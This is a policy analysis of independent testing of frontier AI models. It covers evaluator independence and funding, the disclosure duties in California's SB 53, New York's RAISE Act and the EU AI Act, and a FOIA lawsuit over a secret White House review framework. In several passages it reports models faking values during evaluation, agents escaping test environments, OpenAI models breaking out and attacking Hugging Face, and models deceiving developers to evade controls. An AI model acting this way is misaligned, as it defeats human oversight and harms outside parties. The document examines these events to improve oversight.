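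If it does, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would let the assessment go ahead. Extending the rule on control to cover competitors might not change that, because an investor doesn't necessarily control a company. The forum's letter is also unclear about whether owning part of an evaluator counts as owning it. Under the cardiologists' rule, however, the tie would count because Anthropic competes with OpenAI. Goodfire could present its findings but would have to leave the verdict on OpenAI's safety to someone else.

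Anthropic's investment in Goodfire may be less worrying than it looks. Anthropic could benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI, but it also benefits if Goodfire does well, which is unlikely if Goodfire antagonises the companies it works with. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is probably the bigger threat to its independence, because its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which gives it a more immediate reason to be gentle. Readers should still know about Anthropic's stake.

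### How good are the replies?

The most practical reply is that few people can do this work. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to have the values its developer wants. Many people with this knowledge have worked at AI companies or with their employees.

Very strict rules would also exclude many evaluators. The United Nations Development Programme bars people from evaluating any project they have ever contributed to, and wants evaluators to have no possibility of future contracts in the same area. Applied to AI, the second condition would rule out METR and Transluce, which both expect to work with the companies again. The scarcity of evaluators is a good reason to hire former company staff and disclose their history. It is a weaker reason to keep someone on a team while they negotiate with the company, because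 that conflict usually affects one person for a short time.

Another reply is that disclosure lets readers judge for themselves. Disclosure is better than silence, but readers can't easily tell how much to discount a result, and it works only if people are honest and thorough. At the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), scientific units assess experts' declarations of interest and legal staff validate the assessments. EFSA also publishes the declarations and checks a sample twice a year. METR, by contrast, filled in the AEF-1 checklist about its own staff.

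Asking about each tie separately can also hide their combined effect. *Scenario 6*, from New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, describes a university choosing laboratory services. One adviser left a private laboratory 18 months ago and still sees friends there. He says he has no bias but accepts that others might see one. His colleagues have ties of their own, and according to the guidance, many minor conflicts can become a major issue. The same could be true of METR, which has former company staff, friends and neighbours who work at the companies, and an evaluator in job talks.

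Policies against taking company money leave the other pressures on evaluators in place. The best evidence that evaluators can resist those pressures is what they publish. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought readers could learn little from the results about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and questions, among other problems. At least in this case, criticism didn't end an evaluator's access, since Anthropic gave METR access for the eleven-week assessment three months later.

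But that was a mild test of Anthropic's tolerance. METR had criticised the company's reasoning, and a finding that forced Anthropic to withdraw a product would have cost it much more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR. Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions, which is reassuring about that review. But if a company can block the harshest reviews, the published ones will make evaluators look less critical than they are and the company look safer. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's embedded team.

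METR's record shows that a well-known evaluator can criticise a company and keep working with it. It is much weaker evidence about small, obscure evaluators, which a company could drop without anyone noticing.

An evaluator's independence would matter less if outsiders could see the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If that is right, even an auditor with no ties to the industry would have to rely on judgement that readers can't check.

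### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

A company gets much of its influence from choosing its evaluator, paying it and deciding whether to let it in. The main proposals would each take away some of this power:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current embedded programmes | The company | Often donors, with some free resources from the company | The company stops inviting a critic |
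| Accreditation alone | The company, from an approved list | Usually the company | The company picks the gentlest evaluator on the list |
| Pooled fund | The fund, if its rules allow | Frontier developers together | Developers refuse access or cut their contributions |
| Clearinghouse | A neutral federal body | Companies that opt in | Companies stay out |
| Government assignment | A regulator | Taxpayers or a compulsory levy | Politicians interfere, or the regulator lacks expertise |

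Accreditation means that an official body checks evaluators against minimum standards. It could enforce rules that AEF-1 leaves evaluators to follow voluntarily, such as taking anyone in job talks with the company off the evaluation. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on accreditation, covered in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and discloses a commercial interest, since Schellman, the company Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance. The question is still a good one, but accreditation alone would let a company choose a lenient auditor.

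The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so that companies don't choose their own. It says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. That is a fair description of most testing, but "entirely" exaggerates, since METR has tested Chinese models without their developers' involvement and the UK's AI Security Institute designs its own tests.

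If the clearinghouse chose at random among four accredited evaluators, one that had just written a harsh report would still have a one-in-four chance of getting the next audit. That evaluator's chance might be close to zero if the company chose.

The scheme's weak point is that companies can opt out. An evaluator wouldn't need to please any particular company, but evaluators as a group would need enough companies to stay in and keep paying. Congress could make the fees compulsory. The federation wouldn't simply hand the testing to a federal agency, because recent Supreme Court decisions have put new constraints on agencies' independence and expertise. But partisan pressure could also reach a clearinghouse under federal oversight, so its independence would depend on how Congress designed it.

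A pooled fund would be a simpler way to make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test. Tech Policy Press published a plan for a common AI Assessment Fund, paid for by frontier companies. The plan uses Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began by inspecting steam boilers, as a model of trusted third-party testing. As with the nonprofit grantmaker that Vinh Nguyen proposed, an evaluator's income would not depend on any one company's opinion of it. But the funding alone would not give evaluators access to a company's systems.

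In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht expects opponents of regulation to attack evaluators over their funding and personal histories, especially when those evaluators also argue for laws that would create more work for them. He proposes that evaluators operate more like ordinary for-profit businesses, and that government institutes and civil society groups hire and direct them. A housing or disability group could then decide what to test. Most such groups couldn't afford to hire an evaluator, so they would probably need money from a pooled fund or a levy.

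Only a legal right of access would properly address evaluators' wish to be invited back. The EU is working on such a right for official evaluations of general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would extend it to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. If a regulator chose the evaluator and could enforce these rules, a developer couldn't punish a harsh report by withholding the next model.

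An independent evaluator can still test for the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than people. The centre isn't opposed to outside testing, and its chief technologist signed the forum's letter. The paper's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Under a law like that, an independent auditor could approve a hiring tool that is unfair to applicants, and the employer could then advertise the clean audit to them.

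## What do laws and pledges require developers to publish?

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires developers to report on how they evaluate their most capable models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public disclosures with the EU's, which go to regulators. New York mostly follows California. None of the three laws guarantees the public basic details of a test, such as how many attempts the model got at each task.

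### What each law requires

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Public | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results at release | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to manage risk |
| Regulator only | Risk summaries for internal use; incident reports | Much the same | Full model report; test documentation; serious incidents |
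| What developers may withhold from the public | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar details | Commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken safeguards |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

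The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish these in a system card. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer can lawfully report that there was none.

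A smaller developer with an equally powerful model only has to publish details such as its website and the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to mention evaluations.

The law covers only catastrophic risks, roughly those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or evades control. The law would not cover the National Fair Housing Alliance's test for racial steering.

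Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law exempts both kinds of document from the state's public records act, so people can't obtain them through freedom of information requests. From 2027, the office will report anonymised incident totals once a year.

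A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. But the law requires only summaries, so a developer can leave a bad test out of a summary without redacting anything, and it needn't disclose the omission. The law's ban on materially misleading statements might cover a serious omission, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

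New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's, partly by defining large developers by their revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, so a slow investigation could still delay the report. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules to implement it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California's Attorney General has no such power under SB 53.

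The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, test them adversarially and document the results. A code of practice drafted by independent experts sets out the details. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model that describes their tests and results and explains why they consider the risk acceptable. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories must also normally use independent external evaluators.

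Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The EU's penalties are far larger than California's. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. California could fine the same company $1 million for a missing report, less than half an hour's revenue, and could impose another fine for each further violation.

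### One release under the three laws

Suppose a large developer releases the model from the earlier break-in test in all three places in January 2027. The model solved 12 of 40 tasks, the testers discarded ten more, and an outside evaluator had two days with it. During internal use before the release, an agent running on the model also escaped its test environment and entered another company's server, but nobody was hurt. The laws would guarantee the public this much:

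| Fact about the evaluation | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer sets danger thresholds | Yes, in its framework | In summary, if the developer has to publish one |
| Its overall finding on cyber risk | Yes, in summary | In summary, if the developer has to publish one |
| The score of 12 out of 40 | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| That an outside evaluator took part | Yes | Not necessarily |
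| That the evaluator had only two days | Unclear | No |
| The prompts and number of attempts | No | No |
| The ten discarded tasks | No | No |
| Samples of what the model did | No | No |
| The escape | No | No |

SB 53 requires developers to disclose the "extent" of outside involvement but doesn't define the term. A developer could write that its model "performed below our threshold for serious cyber risk, and an external organisation contributed to the assessment". That would probably satisfy the law, but it would leave out nearly everything McCaslin and colleagues think a reader needs. Many developers publish much more than this, though they don't have to.

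The European public might read even less, but the AI Office would get the samples and could ask for the rest. The office's staff might notice if the samples showed the model cheating. The EU's approach therefore relies on a capable regulator, while California requires developers to publish information that watchdogs such as the Midas Project can use. In practice the laws complement each other, because anyone in Europe can read what a developer publishes to comply with California's law.

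The timing rule in California's SB 53 may help the public most. Under the rule, making a model available for others to use counts as deployment, even if the company calls the release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If SB 53 had been in force and the model had been above the law's computing threshold, Google would have had to publish its summaries on the day of release.

### How SB 53 lost its audits

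SB 53 followed a much tougher bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have created a state board to oversee developers and made them hire independent auditors. Developers would have had to publish redacted records, and the Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted versions. If a model caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

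Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He argued that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it could give people a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He then appointed a working group, whose June 2025 report supported transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

Wiener's next bill followed much of that advice. California Legislature's *SB 53* lists three sponsors, the outside groups that formally promote a bill in California: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The version that Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined that August still had sections on independent audits and on publishing assessments of internal use. Both disappeared in amendments on 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy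 and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what changed after the committee's earlier vote, including:

| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Removed |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Broader | Some types count only if they cause actual harm |
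| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

The committee warned that the last change would remove protection from auditors and red-teamers, who probe a model for weaknesses, if they worked as contractors. An outside evaluator who reported that a company's published results were false would therefore have less protection under SB 53 than a safety employee who reported the same thing.

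Changes to the bill also added requirements that large developers review their frameworks every year and send the state their internal-use summaries. But those summaries are a poor substitute for the public assessments they replaced.

The committee says the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise reported that the law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted more changes. They made four main arguments about disclosure and enforcement:

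- A small company can build a dangerous model, as DeepSeek showed, so the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue.
- Hackers or foreign governments might steal the confidential summaries from the state.
- Making developers justify redactions is less effective than exempting sensitive information altogether.
- A $1 million fine is too much for a paperwork mistake, and companies should get at least 60 days to correct violations.

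The argument about small companies is good and supports wider coverage, since the law lets a small developer publish nothing about its evaluations. The worry about theft is also reasonable, but the groups supported it with a working group passage about disclosing specific vulnerabilities, and a summary can leave those out. Accepting the argument about redactions would leave readers worse off, because they couldn't tell whether a developer had withheld a paragraph or half the report. The complaint about fines is weaker, because $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

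The committee listed more than 50 supporters of the bill, including unions, parents' groups, the Midas Project and Anthropic, but its analysis doesn't show who wrote or saved each clause, so it's unclear how much credit the advocates deserve. The working group had already recommended much of the content, and Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. The sponsors' clearest achievement was helping to turn these voluntary practices into legal duties. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish and explain any significant change within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies basically have to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

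Much the same happened in New York. The final RAISE Act left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat ones.

California has since enacted two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors by 2029, after which unregistered people can't carry out audits needed to comply with state law. Neither law restores the clause that would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor. OpenAI supported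 both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have publicly penalized any developer under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. New York's law isn't in force yet, and the EU's AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August.

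The first public test of SB 53 was the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's defence depended on the model being unable to work alone for long periods. But *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI also said it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. The Attorney General could have demanded the evidence in this dispute over an evaluation, but his office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, so the public doesn't know whether it did.

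Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so outsiders can't bring such a case themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

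Another weakness is that California's disclosure rules didn't cover the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Two models that OpenAI was testing internally had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily.

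OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing. Its proposal would require developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This description fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would not cover an agent that broke into OpenAI's own systems, which California says has also happened.

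Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53 (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Unfair competition law can cover breaches of other statutes, so the case might still involve SB 53.

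The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A reader of every document that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish might never have learned that number. The complaint also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If an attorney general with a subpoena struggles to get a list of incidents, a watchdog that relies on summaries has little chance of getting one.

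Online safety and consumer groups also sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). This demand goes far beyond better disclosure.

### Attempts to override state laws

Congress could override all of these state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of an override tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) describes a letter in which Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed the idea. They argued that states must be able to protect residents, especially children. Congress left the provision out of the defence bill.

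President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. Barmann reported that a comprehensive federal AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

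A federal law could help the public if it set a minimum and let states require more. If it instead copied SB 53 and forbade anything stricter, California could no longer restore the audits it removed. For that reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation attacked the idea of SB 53 as a national standard while accepting it as a first step. Developers have a fair complaint about conflicting rules, since they could have to report the same incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. SB 53 already offers a way to handle this by letting California accept a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own.

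### Promises without penalties

Before these laws, the public relied mainly on voluntary pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to be open about how they carried out the frameworks, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, and to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public took part in assessing risks.

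Like SB 53, the Seoul pledge let each company decide what its framework contained and whether to use outsiders at all. But nobody could enforce the pledge. Mistral signed it and still had no published framework by summer 2026. When British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise, they could only write a letter. California's legislature cited uneven voluntary reporting as a reason to make reporting compulsory. Anthropic added that, without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure.

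The newest pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is vaguer than the Seoul one. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines. A company that decides outside testing isn't appropriate can still say it has kept its promise. Google and Meta didn't sign, so the pledge doesn't apply to them, whereas SB 53 binds large developers whether or not they agree to it.

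## Can the public see how governments test AI models?

The laws that tell developers what to publish are public, but the US government's seven-page procedure for reviewing frontier models before release is secret, although officials have gone through it with several AI companies. A nonprofit sued for a copy in September 2026. By early November it had learned the document's title, date and length, but had none of the text.

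### The White House framework

In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, Trump administration officials told the department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The public therefore lost a source of test results while the government was expanding its testing.

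The pause was meant to last while officials carried out an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directs agencies to create a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and to draw up a voluntary framework with developers within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer gives the government exclusive access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Selected "trusted partners" can also use the model before its general release.

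It's unclear how voluntary the framework is. Ten days after Trump signed the order, a Commerce Department bureau used export control powers to issue a directive to Anthropic, with ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. The directive wasn't part of the framework, but it gave every developer a reason to cooperate. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the lawsuit, calls the overall result a "secret de facto regulatory regime". That may be too strong, since companies can decline to take part, but outsiders can't check what happens to those that decline.

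On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework was complete but wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The executive order classifies the tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. The official seemed to accept that the framework was unclassified, saying that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

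The next day, officials told a handful of technology companies that they wouldn't publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it later that month, Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to press reports summarised in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but defines neither term clearly. It exempts open-source models. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access and restrict access by the developer's staff. Outsiders can't tell from this what a model has to do to pass, who makes the final decision,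 or what happens if the model fails.

### The campaign to publish it

On 9 September, 28 public interest and technology policy organisations asked Trump to release the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the signatories came from both the left and the right. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, thanks the administration for its work on AI and also asks it to develop the framework openly. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

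In an earlier statement, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Americans for Responsible Innovation compared AI oversight to bank regulation, where outside auditors know what counts as a violation. The comparison is useful partly because bank regulators publish the rules but keep most of what examiners find at a particular bank confidential. By that standard, the White House could keep every test result secret but would still have to publish the framework.

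Other critics worried about competition. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps the largest companies because they have read the rules, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If the leaks are right, those developers don't need to follow the framework, so they lose less than Stan suggests. Secrecy probably hurts small developers of closed models most, because they can't tell whether the framework covers their next model or whether to allow an extra month before release.

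Secrecy could also make the reviews less effective. Semafor reported industry fears that companies that hadn't been briefed would stay out because they didn't know enough about what they would be joining. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators warned that companies and foreign governments might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off access to American ones.

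The administration gave the public almost no reasons for secrecy at this stage. The framework should describe how the government protects models from hackers and disloyal insiders during testing. The best reason I can think of for secrecy is that a thief could use those details, which would justify removing a few paragraphs.

### From request to lawsuit

Protect Democracy is a nonpartisan nonprofit that tries to stop the United States from becoming more authoritarian. On 7 August it sent freedom of information requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that had issued the directive to Anthropic. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the framework's full text, the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. It also asked for similar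 records about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which AI companies and others share information about software flaws. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds.

The request also raised the possibility of favouritism, citing press reports that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. It offered no evidence that a donation has affected a review, but outsiders cannot check this if the criteria, participants and results are all secret.

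US law gives agencies 20 working days to answer a request and ten calendar days to decide whether to treat it as urgent. On 17 August, ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office said Protect Democracy had to deliver its request another way, which it did on 25 August. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau didn't reply in time.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three days before the normal deadline for a full answer. It could do this because it was challenging the agencies' failure to hurry. It asked the court to order a search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September, and gave three main reasons for the rush:

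- Congress had to decide whether to extend the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE depends on, which were due to expire on 30 September.
- Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the rules could be out of date before anyone saw them.
- State legislators, investors and independent evaluators were making decisions without knowing what the federal review involved.

The complaint gives an example of the last problem. OpenAI and two outside evaluators published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened, but evaluators still couldn't tell whether the federal review tests for that kind of escape.

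Courts rarely grant emergency orders in freedom of information cases, but have sometimes done so when records would soon lose their value, for instance during an impeachment trial. In this case, the two sides began negotiating instead. The science office soon released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* as almost entirely redacted. The pages showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

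On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms that GOLD EAGLE offered to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. It dropped its request for the names of the companies taking part, which the public would want to know, but a narrower request gives an agency fewer records to search and fewer excuses for delay.

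### The index of withheld records

The government answered on 30 October. ONCD, replying for all four agencies, said it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, not even in part. It supplied a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the contents:

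| Record | Date | Pages | Reasons claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security; another statute; internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a model before release | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; another statute; confidential business information |

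The first message about trusted partners on this list is dated more than a month before the framework, so officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had finished writing the rules. The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. If the labs supplied those lists, as seems likely, a company probably needs to be a customer of a leading lab to be considered.

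The government's answer on legal authority cites only the draft order, which apparently includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index lists no separate legal opinion and no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the government had announced that programme more than three months earlier.

### The four exemptions

**Exemption 1 (national security)** covers records that officials have properly classified. ONCD says releasing these records could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". In August, a White House official described the framework as unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with ONCD's claim. The remark doesn't settle the matter, because US rules allow officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, subject to extra checks. But a judge could reasonably ask when the government classified the framework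 and, if it did so before the August meetings, whether the company staff who attended had security clearances.

**Exemption 3** covers records that another law requires the government to keep secret. ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. The Act is a poor fit for the framework, which the government wrote and showed to companies. It fits the trusted partner messages a little better because they draw on lists submitted to the government, though a customer list isn't obviously information about a cyber threat.

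Agencies normally have to release any harmless parts of a record that they can separate from the rest. But FOIA Advisor describes a case in which a court repeated its view that this requirement doesn't apply to records properly withheld under Exemption 3. If the judge here agreed with both that view and ONCD's reading of the 2015 law, the government could withhold all seven pages of the framework because of one sensitive paragraph.

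**Confidential business information (Exemption 4).** The government cites this exemption only for the trusted partner messages, and it's the most convincing claim of the four. Companies often keep their customer lists private, and rivals would like to see them. The exemption is a much weaker reason to hide how many partners there are or how officials choose them.

**Internal deliberation (Exemption 5).** This exemption lets officials discuss options and get legal advice in private. It easily covers a draft that officials wrote nine days before Trump signed the final order. It's harder to apply to the framework, which is a finished policy, because courts are reluctant to let agencies operate under secret law. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. However, in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a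 federal judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely within the government. The White House has shown the framework to private companies. But the 2013 directive wasn't classified, so that case wouldn't help Protect Democracy defeat the national security claim.

### What the government could safely release

The arguments for keeping test questions and attack methods out of evaluation reports apply to governments too. The government also has good reason to withhold the security arrangements at the test site, and perhaps the partners' names, since a spy who couldn't break into OpenAI might try a partner with early access and weaker defences. It could still publish:

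- which agencies carry out the review and who makes the final decision
- what the government can do if it finds a serious danger, and whether the developer can refuse or appeal
- the legal authority for the review
- how officials choose trusted partners, how many there are, what sectors they work in and whether any is a foreign government
- the dates of each review, once the model is on the market

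This information would not help someone build a weapon or help a developer stay just under the threshold, but much of it would help Congress and competitors judge whether officials treat companies equally.

### What the lawsuit achieved

The lawsuit produced a firm answer and a list of records 84 days after the original request, which is quick under US freedom of information law. The Education Department takes an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

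It's less clear how much time the lawsuit saved. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 requests in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, during which it processed 110 and received 13. At that rate it would clear the backlog in about four months, so an ordinary request might have got an answer in December. But the office might have refused that request without giving reasons. The lawsuit put pressure on it to account for each record, and gives Protect Democracy a chance to challenge its reasons.

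The answer still came a month after Protect Democracy's deadline for it to be useful. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and the public doesn't know whether the framework applied to it. Protect Democracy also needed an outside law firm and several sworn statements from supporters to get this far. A tenants' group or a small consumer organisation would struggle to do the same.

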